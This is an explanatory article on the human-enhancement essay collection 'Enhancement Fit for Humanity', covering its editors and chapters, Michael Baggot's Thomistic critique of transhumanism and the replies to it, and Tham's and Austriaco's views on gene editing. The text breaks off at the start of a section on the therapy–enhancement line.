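# "Enhancement Fit for Humanity" (2022): the essay collection on human enhancement co-edited by Fr. Michael Baggot

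## The book, its editors and the question it asks

*Enhancement Fit for Humanity* (2021), subtitled *Perspectives on Emerging Technologies*, is a collection of seventeen essays on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond what health requires. Its editors are Michael Baggot, Alberto García Gómez, Alberto Carrara and Joseph Tham, scholars at the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum, a Catholic university in Rome. The editors and contributors ask which technical improvements to human beings are good for them, and draw mostly on the Catholic tradition.

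Routledge published the book in its Routledge Studies in Religion series. The 234-page hardback came out on 30 November 2021, the e-book in the same month, and the paperback on 31 May 2023. Citations usually give the year as 2022, as often happens with books published late in the year, but the Athenaeum's own notice gives 2021. Both years refer to the same edition.

### Therapy, enhancement and transhumanism

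Writers on human enhancement usually define it by contrast with therapy, which restores or maintains health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives a working definition of enhancement as biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what is needed to restore or sustain health. The debate is mostly about drugs, surgery, implants and changes to genes, rather than music lessons or fitness training, though these improve people too.

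Growth hormone shows why the line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. A doctor who prescribes it to a child with a diagnosed deficiency is treating a disease. If the same doctor prescribes it to a child with normal hormone levels whose parents want him to be taller, that is enhancement, though the drug is the same. Strictly speaking, then, "enhancement" describes how a technology is used, not the technology itself. As a result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, developers of even a very exotic enhancement will almost always find some therapeutic use to justify their research and bring the product to market.

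Philosophers have tried several ways of fixing the line. The simplest is to leave it to the medical profession, so that treatment is whatever professional standards endorse. But doctors disagree about what medicine is for, and over the years they have brought many new problems into its territory. A firmer proposal appeals to normal function. Medicine, on this account, should bring people back to what human beings of their age and sex can typically do, and anything above that is enhancement. Vaccines are awkward here. They strengthen the body's resistance before any disease appears, sometimes beyond the normal range, and hardly anyone thinks doctors should stop giving them. (Prevention of this kind is worth keeping in mind, because one contributor to the book, Nicanor Austriaco, sets out to defend what he calls therapeutic enhancements.)

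The most common approach is probably to ask whether the patient has a recognisable disease or disability. This settles the growth hormone case, but perhaps too simply. Suppose two boys will grow up equally short, one because of a hormone deficiency and the other because his parents are short. By this test, only the first has a claim on the drug, although their lives as short men may be much the same. Still, disagreement about where to draw the distinction does not make it invalid, and two uses of the same drug do not necessarily deserve the same moral verdict.

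Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and death through technology. Porter, in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, describes its ultimate goal as becoming posthuman. A posthuman is a possible future being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. These aims are much more ambitious than any single enhancement, and someone can favour a memory drug without sharing them. Transhumanists also commonly claim morphological freedom, a right to modify oneself according to one's own desires.

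Transhumanists count on technologies that include nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Together, these four are called the converging technologies, or NBIC. A brain implant, for example, needs electrodes small enough to sit among nerve cells, software to read the signals, and some theory of what the signals mean.

Twentieth-century eugenicists tried to breed better people through socially biased reproductive controls and incentives. Because of that history, advocates of enhancement tend to bear the burden of showing how their proposals differ. Almost nobody in the literature objects to new medical tools for healing. Writers disagree about enhancement beyond healing and about who decides what counts as better.

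### The editors and their setting

Baggot, the first-named editor, is a priest of the Legionaries of Christ, the Catholic congregation that runs the Athenaeum, and was Assistant Professor of Bioethics there when the book came out. García Gómez was Pro-Dean and professor in the Faculty of Bioethics. His field is law, and he holds the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights, a teaching and research programme hosted by the Athenaeum. Carrara, also a Legionary, coordinates a research group in neurobioethics, which covers the ethics of neuroscience and the neuroscience of moral thought. Tham, a professor of bioethics, had already edited *Religious Perspectives on Bioethics and Human Rights* with García Gómez and Kai Man Kwan. That volume came from a 2013 workshop in Hong Kong and brought together scholars of seven traditions, so the religious chapters in the enhancement book continue an existing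 line of work. In May 2023 Baggot, listed by the UNESCO Chair as one of its research scholars, presented the new book at a conference on technology, art and the posthuman at John Cabot University in Rome.

No source confirms that the book grew out of a conference at the Athenaeum, but a good deal of teaching on its subject took place there. In 2017–18 Carrara coordinated a masterclass called "Neurobioethics and Transhumanism", much of it about human head transplantation, which the Italian neurosurgeon Sergio Canavero had announced for December 2017. According to Bovassi's *Opening Lesson 29 September 2017 Masterclass in Neurobioethics*, García Gómez opened the first session with the relation between therapy and enhancement, and asked what kind of social life "super-humans" and ordinary humans could share. Carrara then spoke on the 2045 Initiative, founded by the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry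 Itskov, which aims to move the human personality in stages into a body that does not perish. Carrara later wrote his chapter of the book on the same project.

A closer match is the summer course "Human Enhancement: Bioethical Challenges of Emerging Technologies", which the Athenaeum's School of Bioethics scheduled for 9 to 13 July 2018 under García Gómez's direction. According to a report of a June 2017 meeting, on the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights' page *17th Summer Course in Bioethics. Human Enhancement*, Carrara's research group expected its year of work to take "its final shape" there. The programme in the Chair's announcement, *17th Summer Course in Bioethics July 9 to 13, 2018*, includes arguments for and against enhancement, doping in sport, the temptations of perfection, gender, religious views and legal regulation. All of these topics appear in the book's chapter titles,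 though two others on the programme, military use and moral enhancement, do not. The announcement doesn't name any speakers or mention a planned volume. Some of the essays may have begun at the course, but the only evidence is the similarity between the course and the book.

### Seventeen chapters in four parts

The editors arranged the book by discipline. This list of contents comes from Routledge's page for *Enhancement Fit for Humanity*, with some titles shortened and Laura Palazzani's surname corrected from "Palazzant".

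| Part | Chapter | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 1. Emerging and Converging Technologies in Therapeutics | Francisco José Ballesta |
| Scientific | 2. Cognitive and Memory Neuroenhancement | Mirko Daniel Garasic |
| Scientific | 3. Is Neuroenhancement Ethical or Unethical?: An Open Issue | Donatella Marazziti and Federico Mucci |
| Scientific | 4. Enhancement and Doping in Sports | Simona Pichini |
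| Philosophical | 5. Neurocybernetic Immortality in the Global 2045 Initiative | Alberto Carrara |
| Philosophical | 6. For and Against Human Enhancement | Laura Palazzani |
| Philosophical | 7. Human Nature and the Philosophical Challenges of a Posthuman Society | Louis Melahn |
| Philosophical | 8. Toward the Abolition of the Idea of Human Nature | Elena Postigo Solana |
| Philosophical | 9. Healthier Than Healthy: The Moral Case for Therapeutic Enhancements | Nicanor Pier Giorgio Austriaco |
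| Philosophical | 10. Resisting the Temptations of Perfection | Joseph Tham |
| Philosophical | 11. From Gender to Transgender and Transhumanism | Francesco Giordano |
| Philosophical | 12. A Thomistic Assessment of Contemporary Transhumanism | Michael Baggot |
| Social and legal | 13. Which Juridic Norms Should Regulate New Converging Technologies? | Stefano Semplici |
| Social and legal | 14. The Impact of Neurotechnologies on Human Rights | Alberto García Gómez and Chiara Ariano |
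| Religious | 15. Buddhist Reflections on the Development of Biotechnology | Maria Angela Falà |
| Religious | 16. Islam and Transhumanism | Ilhamallah Chiara Ferrero |
| Religious | 17. Questions and Answers on Human Enhancement in the Jewish Tradition | Mirko Daniel Garasic |

Philosophy takes up nearly half the list, and each of the four editors contributes a chapter. The chapters are not grouped strictly by their writers' disciplines. Garasic, a research scholar of the UNESCO Chair, writes on memory in the scientific part and on Judaism in the religious one. Palazzani is a law professor and a long-serving member of Italy's National Committee for Bioethics, but her chapter is among the philosophical ones, and a philosopher wrote one of the two legal chapters. Semplici teaches social ethics at Tor Vergata University of Rome and chaired UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee from 2011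 to 2015, according to the World Medical Association's *Professor Stefano Semplici* (2021). The religious part has no Christian chapter, but Christian thought appears elsewhere, most openly in Baggot's essay, which judges transhumanism by the standards of Thomism, the philosophy and theology that follow Thomas Aquinas.

The book is not organised by type of enhancement. Brain enhancement gets the most coverage. Chapters 2 and 3 deal with neuroenhancement, the use of drugs or devices to improve memory, attention or mood in healthy people, and chapter 14 covers legal aspects of neurotechnology. No chapter title mentions genes, although a bookseller's listing of *Enhancement Fit for Humanity* (2023) includes CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, among its keywords. The chapters most likely to discuss genes are Ballesta's survey of therapeutics, Austriaco's defence of therapeutic enhancements and Falà's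 reflections on biotechnology.

Chapter 5, by Carrara, is about digital enhancement, including the idea of transferring a mind to a machine. Baggot also addresses digital enhancement in *A Thomistic Assessment of Contemporary Transhumanism as a Postmodern, Secular, Liberal Movement*, where he considers cyborg and "post-biological" forms of identity. No chapter is devoted to moral enhancement, the attempt to make people more just or generous by biomedical means. Pichini's essay on doping concerns the body and fits none of these categories.

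### What "fit for humanity" means

Routledge's description of the book states its question as "what constitutes an enhancement fit for humanity". This wording already takes a mild position, because a test of fitness would be of no use to someone who thought all enhancement wrong or who thought an adult's informed wish settled the matter. The announcement of the 2018 summer course describes a similar dispute between people who defend free use of these technologies in the name of individual autonomy and people who fear harm to users, discrimination between people of different abilities and a wider gap between rich and poor.

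"Humanity" is the harder word because it can mean either the biological species or the community of persons who have rights and deserve respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes many apparent disagreements about enhancement to shifts between these senses. Germline editing, which changes the genes of sperm, eggs or embryos so that descendants can inherit the change, might alter the species without lowering anyone's moral standing. Many Catholic writers have a reason to keep the two senses close together because they accept natural law, the view that reason can discover moral duties from human nature and its proper ends. On that view, describing what human beings are is already part of describing what is good for them. A reader who rejects natural law will want a further argument for that connection.

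The description also appeals to "integral human development", a phrase from Catholic social teaching, above all Pope Paul VI's encyclical *Populorum progressio* (1967). There it means the development of every person and of the whole person, including spiritual life, rather than economic growth alone. This is a demanding standard for enhancement. Biomedical enhancements typically improve one trait at a time, and a gain in one place can be a loss in another. A longer life, for example, may bring longer frailty. Applying the standard means counting both gains and losses for the whole person, and considering who can afford the enhancement. The phrase alone does not settle how to weigh, say, a sharper memory against a flatter mood.

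In a lecture in Bogotá before the book appeared, García Gómez said that bioethicists should stay open to progress and judge a neuroscientific project by its means and its intention, as Marcet reports in *Informed Consent Seminars*. He also argued that human dignity does not derive from the complexity of our biology or from our mental functions. If he is right, transhumanists are mistaken to hope that enhancement can give people greater dignity. But the argument depends on his belief that human beings transcend their material bodies, which few secular transhumanists would accept.

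It is hard to tell whether the other three editors would put it his way, because the published contents include no editors' introduction or preface. The closest thing to a joint statement is the publisher's unsigned description, which the Athenaeum repeats word for word. Its stated aim is "a positive step in an ongoing dialogue" about the promises and perils of the new technologies. It gives no shared test of fitness, which leaves each contributor to say what would make an enhancement fit.

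## Michael Baggot's critique of transhumanism

Baggot's chapter follows the three adjectives in its title: postmodern, secular and liberal. He traces transhumanism to three sources in modern thought and argues that transhumanists have a good aim, but that what they inherited from these sources stops them from reaching it. The adjectives also appear in the title of his doctoral thesis on "the Oxford Transhumanists", which the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum's *Curriculum vitae docenti* dates to 2017–2021. By this term he chiefly means three philosophers who worked at Oxford University. Nick Bostrom was lead author of the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Baggot treats as the movement's catechism. Anders Sandberg wrote the usual definition of morphological freedom. Julian Savulescu argues that parents should use embryo testing to choose the child with the best chance of the best life.

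A true idea can have dubious ancestors, so criticizing transhumanism's origins is not enough. Baggot also has to show that the faults are present in transhumanism now, and his method is meant to help with that.

### Judging a rival by its own aims

Baggot calls his approach "tradition-constituted". The phrase is associated with the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whose proposals Flett reviews in *Alasdair MacIntyre's Tradition-Constituted Enquiry in Polanyian Perspective*. MacIntyre thought that people always reason within some tradition, such as Thomism or liberalism, and that each tradition has its own standards of good argument. He thought traditions could still be compared. For example, a Thomist can learn a rival tradition from the inside, find a problem its followers acknowledge, and try to show that Thomists can solve it but the followers can't with their own resources. Baggot's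 summary of the chapter uses the phrase without naming MacIntyre, so MacIntyre's influence is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

According to Malik's *a book in progress part 18* (2012), MacIntyre argues that moral philosophers since the Enlightenment have had no point of reference for judging between rival moral claims, so their arguments never end. Baggot says much the same about transhumanists.

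Baggot tests transhumanists against the aim of improvement. He calls their desire for constant human improvement admirable and says that Thomists share it, but he thinks transhumanists have no adequate account of what improvement is.

### Three sources of transhumanism

A case makes the argument easier to follow. Anna is a forty-year-old barrister in good health, with an ordinary memory. She wants a surgeon to put an implant in her brain so that she can recall case files word for word. (She is an illustration, not one of Baggot's examples.)

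Baggot begins with the postmodern rejection of metanarratives, the large stories that claim to explain history and everyone's place in it. Examples include the Christian story of creation, fall and redemption and the Marxist story of progress towards a classless society. People who believe such a story know roughly what a human being is and what a human life is for. People without such a story have to put together their own identity, which they can always revise. Baggot argues that this opens the way to fluid identities, including cyborg and even "post-biological" ones. On this view, someone considering an implant need only ask whether it suits the person they want to be, not whether it belongs in a properly human life.

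The postmodern label fits some transhumanists badly. Drawing on the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, Sandberg notes in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body* that transhumanists and their conservative critics both oppose social constructivism. Both believe in some human nature that culture and institutions cannot remake, which is why transhumanists turn to technology such as implants to change it.

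The second source is secular humanism. Secular humanists reject faith in God and rely on natural science to explain the world. Suffering, ageing and death remain, and Baggot thinks transhumanists turn to biomedical enhancement because they look for answers without reference to anything transcendent. Transhumanists would accept much of this description. Porter quotes Max More, an early theorist of the movement, on valuing existence in this life above a supernatural afterlife. If Anna shares that outlook, she expects no later life in which anything she has forgotten will come back to her, so she will need a surgeon if she wants the loss repaired.

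Still, unbelief does not logically imply support for enhancement. Epicurus thought that death was the end and concluded that we should stop fearing it. Many secular people today do not want an implant, and some religious people do. Baggot's claim is more convincing as an intellectual history of why this movement arose among these people.

The last source is political liberalism. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a full view of what makes a life good, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. Political liberals do not want society to rest on any one such doctrine, but want people with different views to live together peacefully, each pursuing a life of their own choosing. Baggot argues that transhumanists develop this ideal into a demand for radical autonomy, and that morphological freedom is the result.

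In *Morphological Freedom*, based on a talk he gave in Berlin in 2001, Sandberg (2013) derives a right to change one's body from the rights to life and to seek happiness. He argues that people can't use either right unless they are free to act, and that they are not free to act if somebody else controls their bodies, so they also have a right to their own bodies. Since a person's happiness may depend on a bodily change, freedom and the right to one's body together give a right to make that change. Sandberg extends this to the brain, arguing that if we have freedom of thought, we must be free to alter the organ we think with.

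The right is a negative one, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help. Anna may have her implant, but nobody has to pay for it or approve of it, and neither her employer nor the state may force one on her colleagues. Sandberg thinks that protection from coercion may be the most compelling reason to accept the right. He imagines an official in a national health service who wants to save money by curing disabled people whether or not they wish it. He thinks disabled people need a recognised right to have a different body, because even if forced treatment were banned, the official could still denounce those who refused as a waste of public resources.

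Baggot shares the worry about state power, but he finds no guidance on how to use the freedom. His criticism does not require the state to supply that guidance. Bagnulo points out that MacIntyre thought a modern state that adopted a view of the human good would only degrade it, and gave Franco's Spain as an example.

### The three faults

Baggot finds tendencies towards moral relativism, nihilism and divisive individualism in transhumanism. He says that together they keep the movement from achieving its own noble goal of human betterment.

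Relativism is the most important of these for his argument. If no account of the good holds for everyone, "better" is likely to end up meaning "preferred". Anna's implant would certainly improve her recall, but a relativist can only ask her what she prefers when deciding whether it would improve her as a person.

Nihilism here means the loss of any purpose that human beings do not invent for themselves. Baggot described something close to it in a September 2023 paper on the "technocratic paradigm". According to the abstract in the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum's *Prof. Fr. Michael Baggot, LC, at the Thomistic Institute*, people with a technocratic mindset see the world as only "meaningless raw matter" on which to impose human goals. Applied to Anna, the criticism would be that she treats her memory as material to upgrade without asking what memory is for. A Thomist could answer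 that question by citing Aquinas, who counted memory among the parts of prudence. On this view, a good memory matters because it helps a person judge and act well, which perfect recall of every insult might make harder.

The charge of individualism is clearest in how Anna's implant affects other barristers. Once she can recite a thousand pages, they have a reason to get implants that they don't want. Under morphological freedom, no one may force them to, but they have no protection against competition. Sandberg says that individuals have obligations to one another, but he holds that these can never override the basic right. He also expects new technologies to become cheap and spread quickly, which would narrow the gap between rich and poor. Lower prices wouldn't help a barrister who doesn't want an implant, since she could no longer decline on the grounds that she couldn't afford one.

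### The exchange with Sandberg in Madrid

Baggot's best evidence for the charge of relativism is an exchange he had with Sandberg, the keynote speaker at a 2021 conference on transhumanism in Madrid. Baggot recalls it in a March 2024 essay for the Nanovic Institute at the University of Notre Dame. He asked Sandberg in public which system of values should direct these powerful technologies. Sandberg cheerfully answered that the movement had room for Kantians, Nietzscheans, utilitarians and conservatives. Having heard about Baggot's research, he added Thomists to the list.

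Baggot thought this confirmed his suspicions. He heard no standard based on human nature or natural law for deciding between the rival schools, and he concluded that the Oxford philosophers were brilliant but that their "fundamental moral subjectivism" left them unable to give reliable guidance. He doubts that this outlook will help commissions decide how to use gene editing or brain implants, and he expects the weak and frail to suffer most. This account comes only from Baggot, who wrote it about three years after the event.

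Sandberg's answer, as Baggot reports it, does not establish subjectivism, the view that moral claims only express the attitudes of the people who make them. The answer was about who can belong to the movement, and a movement can be neutral between moral theories without holding that none of them is true. Kantians, utilitarians and Thomists can all campaign against torture, but this doesn't imply that the campaigners think torture is a matter of taste. The Kantian on Sandberg's list believes that the moral law binds everyone, as does the Thomist.

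Sandberg's writings also count against the charge. In the 2001 talk he argued from rights and said he was fairly certain that most of his arguments would carry over to other ethical frameworks. In the later chapter on the limits to transforming the body, he considers several possible grounds for the right, including human nature, human interests and autonomy, each of which would limit it. A right based on autonomy can't cover changes that destroy autonomy, and one based on interests won't normally cover a wish to become permanently less intelligent. He also considers the idea that each field, such as sport or art, makes its own rules. He objects that such rules may be arbitrary and leave no way to condemn a group that follows others, which a convinced subjectivist would hardly see as a problem.

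But part of Baggot's complaint still holds, and Sandberg nearly concedes it. He writes that the bare right "does not imply much without a grounding", and he never settles on one. He ends by calling for exploration, since there is "no single body, no single perfection". Suppose Anna's implant sharpened her memory but made her colder towards her children. A utilitarian would add up the gains and losses, a Kantian might ask whether she could still govern herself by reason, and a Thomist would ask how the implant had affected her capacity to love. They could well disagree, and Anna could not settle the disagreement by appealing to transhumanism alone.

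How serious this defect is depends on what one expects of a movement. Transhumanists could say that they offer a cause and leave moral theory to moral theorists. Adopting natural law would not solve this problem for the commissions that worry Baggot, because many of their members would reject it, and even people who accept it disagree about what it requires.

Baggot makes a better argument elsewhere in the same essay. He observes that Savulescu claims neutrality on metaphysical questions but in practice accepts the destruction of embryos, which presupposes that early embryos are not persons. Sandberg's 2001 talk has a similar gap. He limits his case to informed, consenting adults and sets aside what he calls "pre-persons", a term that implies they are not yet persons. This is a real problem for anyone who claims to be neutral, but it doesn't support the charge of relativism. People who act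 on a firm view of who counts as a person have a standard, even if Baggot thinks it is the wrong one.

### A secular doctrine of last things

Baggot turned from ethics to theology in *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology* (2024), an article in the Catholic journal *Nova et Vetera* that grew out of a December 2022 conference paper. Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with death, judgement and the life to come. Baggot argues that transhumanists, although they criticise religion, have their own eschatology, with parts borrowed from both Christian orthodoxy and Christian heresies.

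Baggot draws on the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who grew up as a fundamentalist Christian, lost her faith, became a transhumanist and then gave that up too. At Bible school she had learned that history passes through a series of ages leading to a millennial kingdom. Later she read the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes evolutionary eras leading to a "singularity", an explosion of machine intelligence after which people could upload their minds and live for ever. She came to see Kurzweil's account as a secular descendant of the Christian one.

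The word "transhuman" has a religious history. An 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso* uses "transhuman change" to describe a joy that words can't convey. Baggot traces the hope of overcoming death by technical means from the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who sought an elixir of life, to the Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He says the biologist Julian Huxley removed the religious content.

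Baggot objects to digital immortality on philosophical grounds. As a Thomist, he holds that a human person is a unity of animal and spiritual dimensions, and that human actions show that the body is part of what we are. A technician who copied a dead person's personality into a computer would therefore produce only a replica, and the person would still be dead. Philosophers who think that a person consists of memories and character, whatever carries them, will reject his premise. But non-Thomists may also see a difficulty. If the technician made the copy while the original person was still alive, there would be two of them, and the original would take little comfort in knowing that the copy would live on. These objections don't apply to Anna, whose implant is in her own living brain.

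Baggot's alternative is theosis, or divinization, the old Christian teaching that God's grace can raise human beings to a share in divine life. He thinks transhumanists are right to want to go beyond the present human condition but wrong about how to do it.

The article is hard to reconcile with the chapter. The chapter presents transhumanists as heirs of people who gave up grand narratives, while the article attributes to them one of the grandest, with successive ages and a final deliverance from death. The two accounts may describe different people. Sandberg, who envisions many bodies and no single perfection, fits the chapter better, and Kurzweil fits the article. If so, "transhumanism" is too broad a category for a single diagnosis.

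### Lincoln Cannon's reply

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, made a related complaint. *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology* (Cannon, 2024) replies to the *Nova et Vetera* article and does not discuss the book. Cannon mainly objects that Baggot claims to criticise transhumanism as a whole but criticises only segments of it. Baggot mentions forerunners such as Fedorov and Teilhard but not today's explicitly religious transhumanists, whether Mormon, Christian or members of the Terasem movement. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which republished the reply in 2024, summarises Cannon's view as the belief that humanity should learn to be compassionate creators.

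Cannon agrees with much of the article. He accepts that many secular transhumanists are religious without recognising it, that some disdain the body, and that they neglect grace. He calls theosis the most powerful doctrine of Christianity. But he is a materialist about the soul and thinks belief in a supernatural heaven is escapist, so he expects technology to help make people divine. He also thinks that uploading a mind can be consistent with reverence for the body, which Baggot's argument about replicas rules out.

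Cannon has a point about scope, though Baggot does describe the movement as "largely" secular. The same objection applies to the chapter, which has "secular" in its title. If devout Mormons want radical enhancement, loss of faith can't fully explain why people want it.

### What Baggot has said since

Baggot does not appear to have answered Cannon directly, but he did meet the objection in person on 15 May 2025, at a panel called "Transhumanism: The Last Heresy?". The organiser's notice, the Institute for Human Ecology's *Transhumanism* (2025), called the movement a "deeply anti-human ideology". Baggot's remarks were milder. Plasterer's *How Should Christians Respond to Transhumanism?* (2025) reports that he saw "a lot of room for common ground" when a religious transhumanist asked him what in the movement was compatible with Christian faith. He said that human beings are co-creators, so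 long as they remember that they depend on a creator who gave them their nature. He rejected radical self-creation but accepted that some enhancements of the body might be appropriate.

The heresies he had in mind were Manichaeism and Pelagianism. The Manichaeans held that matter was evil, and Baggot sees a similar view in the wish to extract the mind from the body. The Pelagians thought that people could become good without the special help of grace, which he compares with the hope of saving ourselves by technology. In remarks that Heatherington (2025) quotes in *Panelists*, he said that transhumanists have an acute sense of the consequences of sin but have lost the rest of the story and see human beings as "cosmic orphans".

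When asked whether modified humans would still be human, Baggot replied that enhancement might produce a new biological species, but not "a new philosophical species". Thomists define a human being as a rational animal, and a heavily modified descendant would still be one, so natural law would still apply. A Thomist therefore could not object to an implant like Anna's on the grounds that it would stop her from being human. The objection would have to rest on its effects on her life and on other people.

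Baggot argues this way in *CNA Explains*, a September 2025 article in the National Catholic Register. He praises the effort of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, to restore independence to paralysed patients. His concerns about millions of healthy people using implants include mental privacy, the manipulation of thoughts and the effects of constant connection on mental health. He doesn't call such use wrong in itself. Safe and effective improvements in cognition "can contribute to a good life if used wisely", he writes, but they can't ensure moral or spiritual growth. He would give Anna a conditional yes, with several questions to answer first. He is much firmer about screening embryos for desirable traits, which he says the Church refuses to support. The article also names the Mormon and Christian Transhumanist Associations, which partly answers Cannon's complaint.

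By June 2026 Baggot was arguing that transhumanists are "settling for too little", as he told the American radio programme On Point in *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*. Religious critics more often accuse them of overreaching. In his view, transhumanists offer more of the present life, measured by an ideal of strength and cleverness, whereas grace offers a different quality of life and is open to people who could never afford an implant. This contrast will persuade only those who believe in grace, but his point about cost does not depend on theology.

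Baggot wrote in March 2024 that he was finishing a full-length book. His faculty page at the Angelicum, the Dominican university in Rome where he also teaches, lists a manuscript on a Thomistic evaluation of transhumanism as under review, but the book does not seem to have been published. The page also mentions a chapter on posthuman destiny for a De Gruyter series on religion and human enhancement. It may be for Hughes, Umbrello and Calì's *Theology of Human Enhancement in Western Traditions* (2026), which the publisher has announced.

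## What other contributors say about altering genes and brains

Joseph Tham, a priest trained as a physician, and Nicanor Austriaco, a priest trained as a molecular biologist, had both written about gene editing before the book came out. Tham's "Resisting the Temptation of Perfection" and Austriaco's "The Moral Case for Therapeutic Enhancement" appeared one after the other in the spring 2017 issue of The National Catholic Bioethics Quarterly, right after a piece by Jennifer Doudna, one of the scientists who developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Tham's and Austriaco's chapters in the book have almost the same titles as their articles, so they probably grew out of them, though they may differ in substance.

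From the titles, one would expect the two to disagree. They do, but less than it seems.

### Tham's case against genetic perfection

In *Resisting the Temptation of Perfection*, Tham (2017) imagines doctors in the near future offering Catholic couples a child who will be free of genetic disorders, immune to many infections, long-lived, good-looking, and unusually clever and athletic. The procedure is safe, effective and affordable. But it requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors create several embryos, keep the most promising and discard the others, and the Catholic Church prohibits this. Meanwhile, the couples' friends are buying their own children an advantage in university admissions and the job market.

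For a couple who accept the Church's teaching, the ban on IVF already settles the matter, but Tham wants deeper reasons. He asks whether genetic perfection would be desirable if scientists had dealt with the risks and governments had made the technology available to everyone on fair terms, or whether it would impoverish us, "paradoxically making us less human". He bases his answer on the virtues, which he defines, following Aristotle, as lasting dispositions to do good well.

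Prudence is the ability to see a situation as it is and to choose the right means to a good end. Tham thinks parents can learn it from literature, and he takes three examples from an anthology by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. In a story by Nathaniel Hawthorne, a scientist obsessed with his beautiful wife's birthmark kills her by removing it. Homer's Odysseus turns down an immortal life with a nymph and goes home to his ageing wife. Mark Twain, after his adult daughter's death, writes that he would not bring her back, because death is the most precious of gifts. These examples are uneven as arguments. Hawthorne's heroine dies because the procedure is unsafe, but Tham has already set safety aside. Twain wrote in grief, and few parents would take his remark as advice about a living child. Odysseus is the best example of the three because he understands what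 he is offered and still prefers his wife.

In his discussion of justice, Tham returns to fairness, although he had begun by supposing that problem solved. He argues that people can face pressure even under fair laws. In some sports, doping has become routine, and athletes who refuse it lose their place. Employers and insurers may find out about people's genes. Parents who decline enhancement might one day be blamed, or even punished, for having a disabled child. These points are plausible, but they mean that his opening supposition was too generous. Part of his case still rests on unfairness, and would not persuade someone who thought good policy could prevent it.

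Tham's example of fortitude is the film *Gattaca* (1997), set in a society that discriminates against people whose parents conceived them naturally. Vincent, one of these "invalids", becomes an astronaut through determination, while his genetically favoured rivals lack drive. Tham concludes that human flourishing requires effort. He also cites a remark by Leon Kass, who led the President's Council, that Homer's gods are ageless and beautiful but live shallow lives. But Vincent needs so much courage mainly because his society is unjust to him. In the fair world that Tham asked us to imagine, he could have applied like anyone else. Enhancement also wouldn't remove the need for effort, since a child genetically edited to have a gift for the violin would still have to practise.

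Tham makes a better argument from temperance, or moderation. He tells of China's first emperor, who took mercury to become immortal and died of it before he was fifty. He also cites the theologian Romano Guardini, who thought that people could master technological power only by accepting their limits. The concern here is how choosing affects the person who chooses. Parents who have picked their child's height may want to pick his eyesight and then his temperament, and may find it harder to accept him if he turns out differently. Safer technology and fairer access would not remove that risk.

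The last step is hope, the Christian virtue of trusting in God's providence. Tham says parents should not be too concerned with controlling their genetic future. He draws on Benedict XVI's encyclical *Spe salvi* (2007), in which the pope argued that technology can never remove all suffering, because human beings are finite and do wrong. Tham adds that other people's weaknesses give us opportunities to be compassionate.

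Without some limit, this reasoning would count against antibiotics, since a father could trust in providence and leave his daughter's pneumonia untreated. Tham plainly doesn't want that, so he needs to distinguish healing a child from perfecting one. Yet he says in the same article that this distinction is very hard to maintain.

### Austriaco on designing children

In *Begotten Not Made*, an essay for the magazine *Plough*, Austriaco (2018) starts from the difference between therapeutic and non-therapeutic gene editing. He calls editing therapeutic if it delays, prevents or treats disease or disability. Non-therapeutic editing aims at some other good, often an advantage over other people, as when parents want a taller or cleverer child.

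He also separates editing of somatic cells, meaning all the body's cells except eggs and sperm, from germline editing. Somatic editing could treat sickle cell disease, for example. In this disease, a change of one letter in the DNA, from A to T, bends red blood cells into a sickle shape, so that they clog blood vessels and damage organs. Doctors could take blood stem cells from a patient, change the T back to an A and return the cells to her bone marrow, which would then make normal blood. She would be well, but she could still pass the disease on, because her eggs would still carry the T.

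Since Austriaco's definition of therapy includes prevention, an intervention can be both therapy and enhancement. For example, editing a healthy woman's cells so that she could not catch malaria would go beyond what her health required, but it would still count as therapy under his definition because its purpose is to prevent illness. Austriaco does not discuss such a case in the essay or say whether he would allow a therapeutic change that children inherit.

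He thinks secular ethicists tend to believe that people can lose their dignity through pain or disability, and so could gain some by becoming stronger or cleverer. He opposes this view and holds that human beings have an intrinsic dignity, because God made them in his image, and that they can never lose it. He overgeneralizes about secular ethics, since Kant's followers also believe in a dignity that illness can't remove. His argument also doesn't support his conclusion, because if nothing can take away a child's dignity, her parents' choice of her genes can't.

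Austriaco's argument rests mainly on the relationship between parents and children. He asked his students at Providence College how they would feel if they discovered that their parents had designed them. One said she would always wonder whether her parents would have loved her as she was supposed to have been. Another would worry about falling short of their expectations, and a third feared he would hate them for making him something he did not want to be. Austriaco argues that design makes a child's sense of self depend on somebody else's whims. Three replies from a priest's own students are weak evidence, and many parents burden children with expectations without altering their genes. Still, the replies support where he draws the line, because it is hard to imagine any of the three resenting parents who had spared them sickle cell disease.

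The two priests, Tham and Austriaco, agree about designing clever or athletic children. But Tham imagines couples whose children get both resistance to infection and athletic talent, and he judges the combination as a whole. Austriaco would judge the two traits separately. Tham's reflections on striving and self-acceptance apply well enough to the talent but hardly to the resistance, which leaves the child with as much to strive for as before. The priests' main disagreement is over whether anyone can keep the two separate.

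### Whether the line between therapy and enhancement will hold

Tham expects gene editing to spread first from therapy to enhancement and then from somatic cells to eggs, sperm and embryos. His evidence is the history of IVF, which doctors developed for infertile married couples. Fertile couples now use it to choose a child's sex, and single women use it to conceive.

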